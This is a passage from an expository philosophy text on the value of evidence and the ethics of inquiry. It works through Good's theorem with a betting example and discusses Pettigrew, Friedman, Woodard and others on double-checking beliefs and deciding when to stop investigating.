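| What taking the bet contributes | −0.44 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| What declining contributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If you don't look at the app, you have to choose one row for both columns, and the better row is worth 0.49. If you look, you can choose the better figure in each column by declining after an alarm and taking the bet otherwise, which is worth 0 + 0.93. Looking therefore raises the value of your decision by 44 cents.

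Good's proof is a general version of this. Let f(j, k) be the contribution of choice j when the test has result k. Then

$$\max_j \sum_k f(j,k) \;\le\; \sum_k \max_j f(j,k)$$

The left side is the best you can do if you must make the same choice whatever the result, and the right side is the best you can do if you choose after seeing the result. The right side can't be smaller, because you could still make the same choice whatever you saw.

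The test is worth something only if it might change what you do. If your friend asks for just 1 dollar should you be wrong, an alarm still leaves you with a credence of 0.52, and you would take the bet anyway. The value of the test rises and then falls again as the possible loss grows:

| Possible loss | Value without the test | Value with the test | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
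| $10 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| $50 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| $200 | 0 (you decline) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| $1,000 | 0 (you decline) | 0 (you decline) | 0 |

In the last row, even the app's silence would not make you confident enough to bet.

With 50 dollars at stake, you would be right to rely on Arsenal's win if you had to answer at once, and you are also right to check first if you can. These are compatible because whether to bet and whether to check are different choices with different stakes ratios. If you skip the test and you are right about the win, you avoid only a 1 percent chance that a false alarm will cost you a dollar, which comes to 1 cent. If you are wrong, skipping the test costs you 90 percent of 50 dollars, or 45 dollars. The stakes ratio is therefore 4,500 to 1 for skipping the test, compared with 50 to 1 for the bet. Your odds of 99 to 1 are high enough for the bet but far too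 low to justify skipping a free test.

Good's theorem is about expected value, so true evidence can still leave someone worse off. Pettigrew (2024) gives an example in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. You think that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to you, and going out is worth 14 in the sun, 6 in the wind and 1 in the rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so you would stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so you go, but it is windy and you get 6 instead of 8. The theorem guarantees only that such losses don't outweigh the gains when each is weighted by its probability.

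When deciding whether to look at more evidence, you also have to allow for the possibility that you are wrong. Beddor imagines that you know your flight leaves from gate G30, though you aren't quite certain of it. If you ignore every possibility that conflicts with what you know, the departures board can only confirm the gate or send you to the wrong one, so you should avoid looking at it. Beddor takes this as a reason to include the other possibilities. If you were certain of the gate, and would stay certain whatever the board showed, looking would neither help nor harm you.

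### Evidence with no use, and evidence worth avoiding

People sometimes look things up without having a decision to make. Beddor describes Rene, who reads in the library about obscure subjects that she knows she will never put to use. She learns something from one book and knows that the next book on the shelf also discusses it. It would be odd for her to avoid that book just to protect what she knows, but Good's theorem doesn't explain why, because none of her decisions depend on what she reads.

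Graham Oddie proved a similar theorem about accuracy. On any of the usual ways of measuring how far a credence is from the truth, you should expect free evidence to bring your credences closer to the truth, or at least not to take them further away. In the football example, if we measure inaccuracy by the square of the distance, the expected inaccuracy of your credence is 0.0099 before you look at the app and about 0.0057 after. So even when the possible loss is 1 dollar and the app is useless for the bet, you should still expect it to make your credence about the match more accurate.

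The theorems assume that you will respond to the evidence well. Beddor thinks you can reasonably avoid reading BuzzFeed if you know you give too much credence to anything you read there. He also mentions people who give extra weight to the worst that could happen. Buchak has shown that turning down free evidence can be the better choice by their own standards, because the evidence may mislead them. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to weigh risks in that way.

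Evidence can also be harmful for reasons unrelated to its bearing on the truth. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* describes Bill, who must jump from the thirteenth floor of a burning building to survive. He believes, not very firmly, that he has the nerve to do it, and he thinks he will fail if he stops believing it. So he avoids estimating the height or thinking about his fear of heights. This seems sensible, but he does it because he needs the belief, and he would have the same reason if the belief were false.

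### Asking about what you already believe

Jane Friedman has argued that a person shouldn't wonder whether something is so while believing that it is, and none of this shows otherwise. On her view, belief settles a question in a way that no credence does, so someone who believes an answer ought not to be inquiring into the question at the same time. Similarly, on Peirce's belief–doubt model, a person has no reason to inquire until something makes her doubt.

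The view explains why it sounds wrong to say "Arsenal won, and I'm wondering whether they won". It also fits the case of Lottie, who has a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose but no belief about it. Nobody would find it strange if she watched the draw to find out.

People check things that they seem to believe. You might lock the front door, walk to the gate, and go back to try the handle, even though you would have told a neighbour that the door was locked. Elise Woodard argues that a person can know something and still reasonably double-check it, for instance to become more certain or to make the belief better able to withstand later doubts. Arianna Falbo rejects the rule against inquiring into what one already believes, because an inquirer may want to confirm an answer rather than find one.

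Pettigrew analyses such cases with Good's theorem. In a case he compares to one of Woodard's, you pack your favourite hot sauce in your luggage and open the bag three days later to check that it's there. When you packed it, you could see it, and your credence was perhaps 0.99. Now you have only a memory of seeing it, which may support a credence of 0.9. Checking restores your earlier confidence. The locked door is different because your evidence hasn't faded. If the door didn't open when you first pulled the handle, it almost certainly won't open the second time, so pulling again can raise your credence only slightly. That slight increase may still justify a short walk if a burglary would be bad enough.

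Friedman could reply that you stop believing the door is locked for as long as it takes to check. A person who runs back to the house in a panic probably has stopped believing it, but that is a strange description of someone who strolls back while assuring her neighbour that the door is locked. The earlier account of Sarah and the sandwiches fits this case better. Sarah can keep her belief about which sandwich is almond butter without relying on it for Algernon's lunch. Likewise, you can keep believing that you locked the door without using that as a premise when you decide whether to go back. If you did use it, you would have to conclude that going back was pointless.

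On this description, Friedman is right that you can't take an answer as given and investigate it in the same piece of reasoning. But taking an answer as given is what Bratman calls acceptance, which differs from belief, so this conflict need not stop you from investigating what you believe.

### When to stop

Even if you may go on looking into a question, you needn't do so for ever. Ye remarks that knowledge allows us to end an inquiry only in the sense that we may stop looking for more evidence, not that we may ignore evidence we have just acquired. This difference makes sense if your opinion should depend on the evidence you have. Until you read it, a copy of the *Guardian* doesn't affect how probable it is, on your evidence, that Arsenal won.

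Pettigrew argues that you should stop when you would expect to do better by spending your time on something else. Adding more apps to the 50-dollar bet illustrates this. Suppose that the first app, which was worth 44 cents, raises no alarm, and that you could consult a second one that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently. The second is worth less than 4 cents, because your credence in a win has already risen to 0.999. If it raises no alarm either, a third is worth nothing by itself, since you would take the bet even if the third raised an alarm. (A third and a fourth together would be worth about half a cent, because two alarms would change your mind.) If the trouble of consulting each app is as bad for you as losing a cent, you should consult two apps and then place your bet.

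For someone who wants only to be accurate, there is no point at which she should stop looking for evidence, unless she is certain. Pettigrew agrees with Avery Archer and Christopher Willard-Kyle that, short of certainty, a person who knows the answer to a question can nearly always improve her position further. A detective who knows that the suspect was at the scene could keep collecting evidence of this. But each further piece will tend to improve her opinion less, and eventually she would do better to ask whether the suspect had a motive. So she should end the inquiry when she has something more valuable to do, and having a settled belief doesn't by itself determine when that is.

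The same consideration can justify leaving evidence unused. Pettigrew adapts an example of Friedman's in which Jane, a glazier, is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building so that she can bid for a contract. She overhears that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west. She could work out which way Park Avenue runs, since she knows the two are parallel, but she sensibly doesn't, because she would lose count. If she overheard a stranger describing a numb face, blurred vision in one eye and trouble walking, she ought to stop counting and think about what was wrong. Whether she should attend to what she hears depends on how much it matters, and she may have had no opinion about either subject before.

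### Beliefs and resolutions

We still need to explain why a settled belief feels like something that ought to stay settled. On Richard Holton's view, beliefs and intentions are both fairly stable states that let people with limited minds plan without reconsidering every question. A resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to resist inclinations she expects to have later. Someone who resolves to run every morning does better not to reconsider at six o'clock, when it is cold and she is in bed. But if she sprains her ankle, she ought to reconsider, and it would be stubborn to run.

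If beliefs are like this, it can be reasonable not to reopen a question even though you could. Suppose you lie awake wondering whether you locked the door. You remember locking it, and you have learned nothing since. Going over the memory again will give you no new evidence, so you may as well treat the question as closed and go to sleep. But if you hear the door bang in the wind, you have new evidence and should get up to check.

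The comparison with the runner doesn't justify the resolution that Kripke's dogmatist makes. The runner has reason to distrust her judgement at six o'clock because she expects comfort to distort it. You have no such reason to distrust your judgement after reading the *Guardian*, since you will then know what it reports as well as everything you know now. The cases are alike only if you expect to respond badly to what you read, as you might with BuzzFeed.

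Reconsidering without new evidence can also be worthwhile. The historian who rechecks her sums learns nothing new about emigration, but she may find that she added a column wrongly. Rechecking has no value under the standard version of Good's theorem, which assumes that a person has already drawn every conclusion that follows from her evidence. Pettigrew discusses a way to relax that assumption, which goes back to Ian Hacking and treats working out a consequence as learning something new. The historian can then decide whether to check her arithmetic as you decided whether to look at the app, by asking how likely she is to find a mistake and what she would change if she did.
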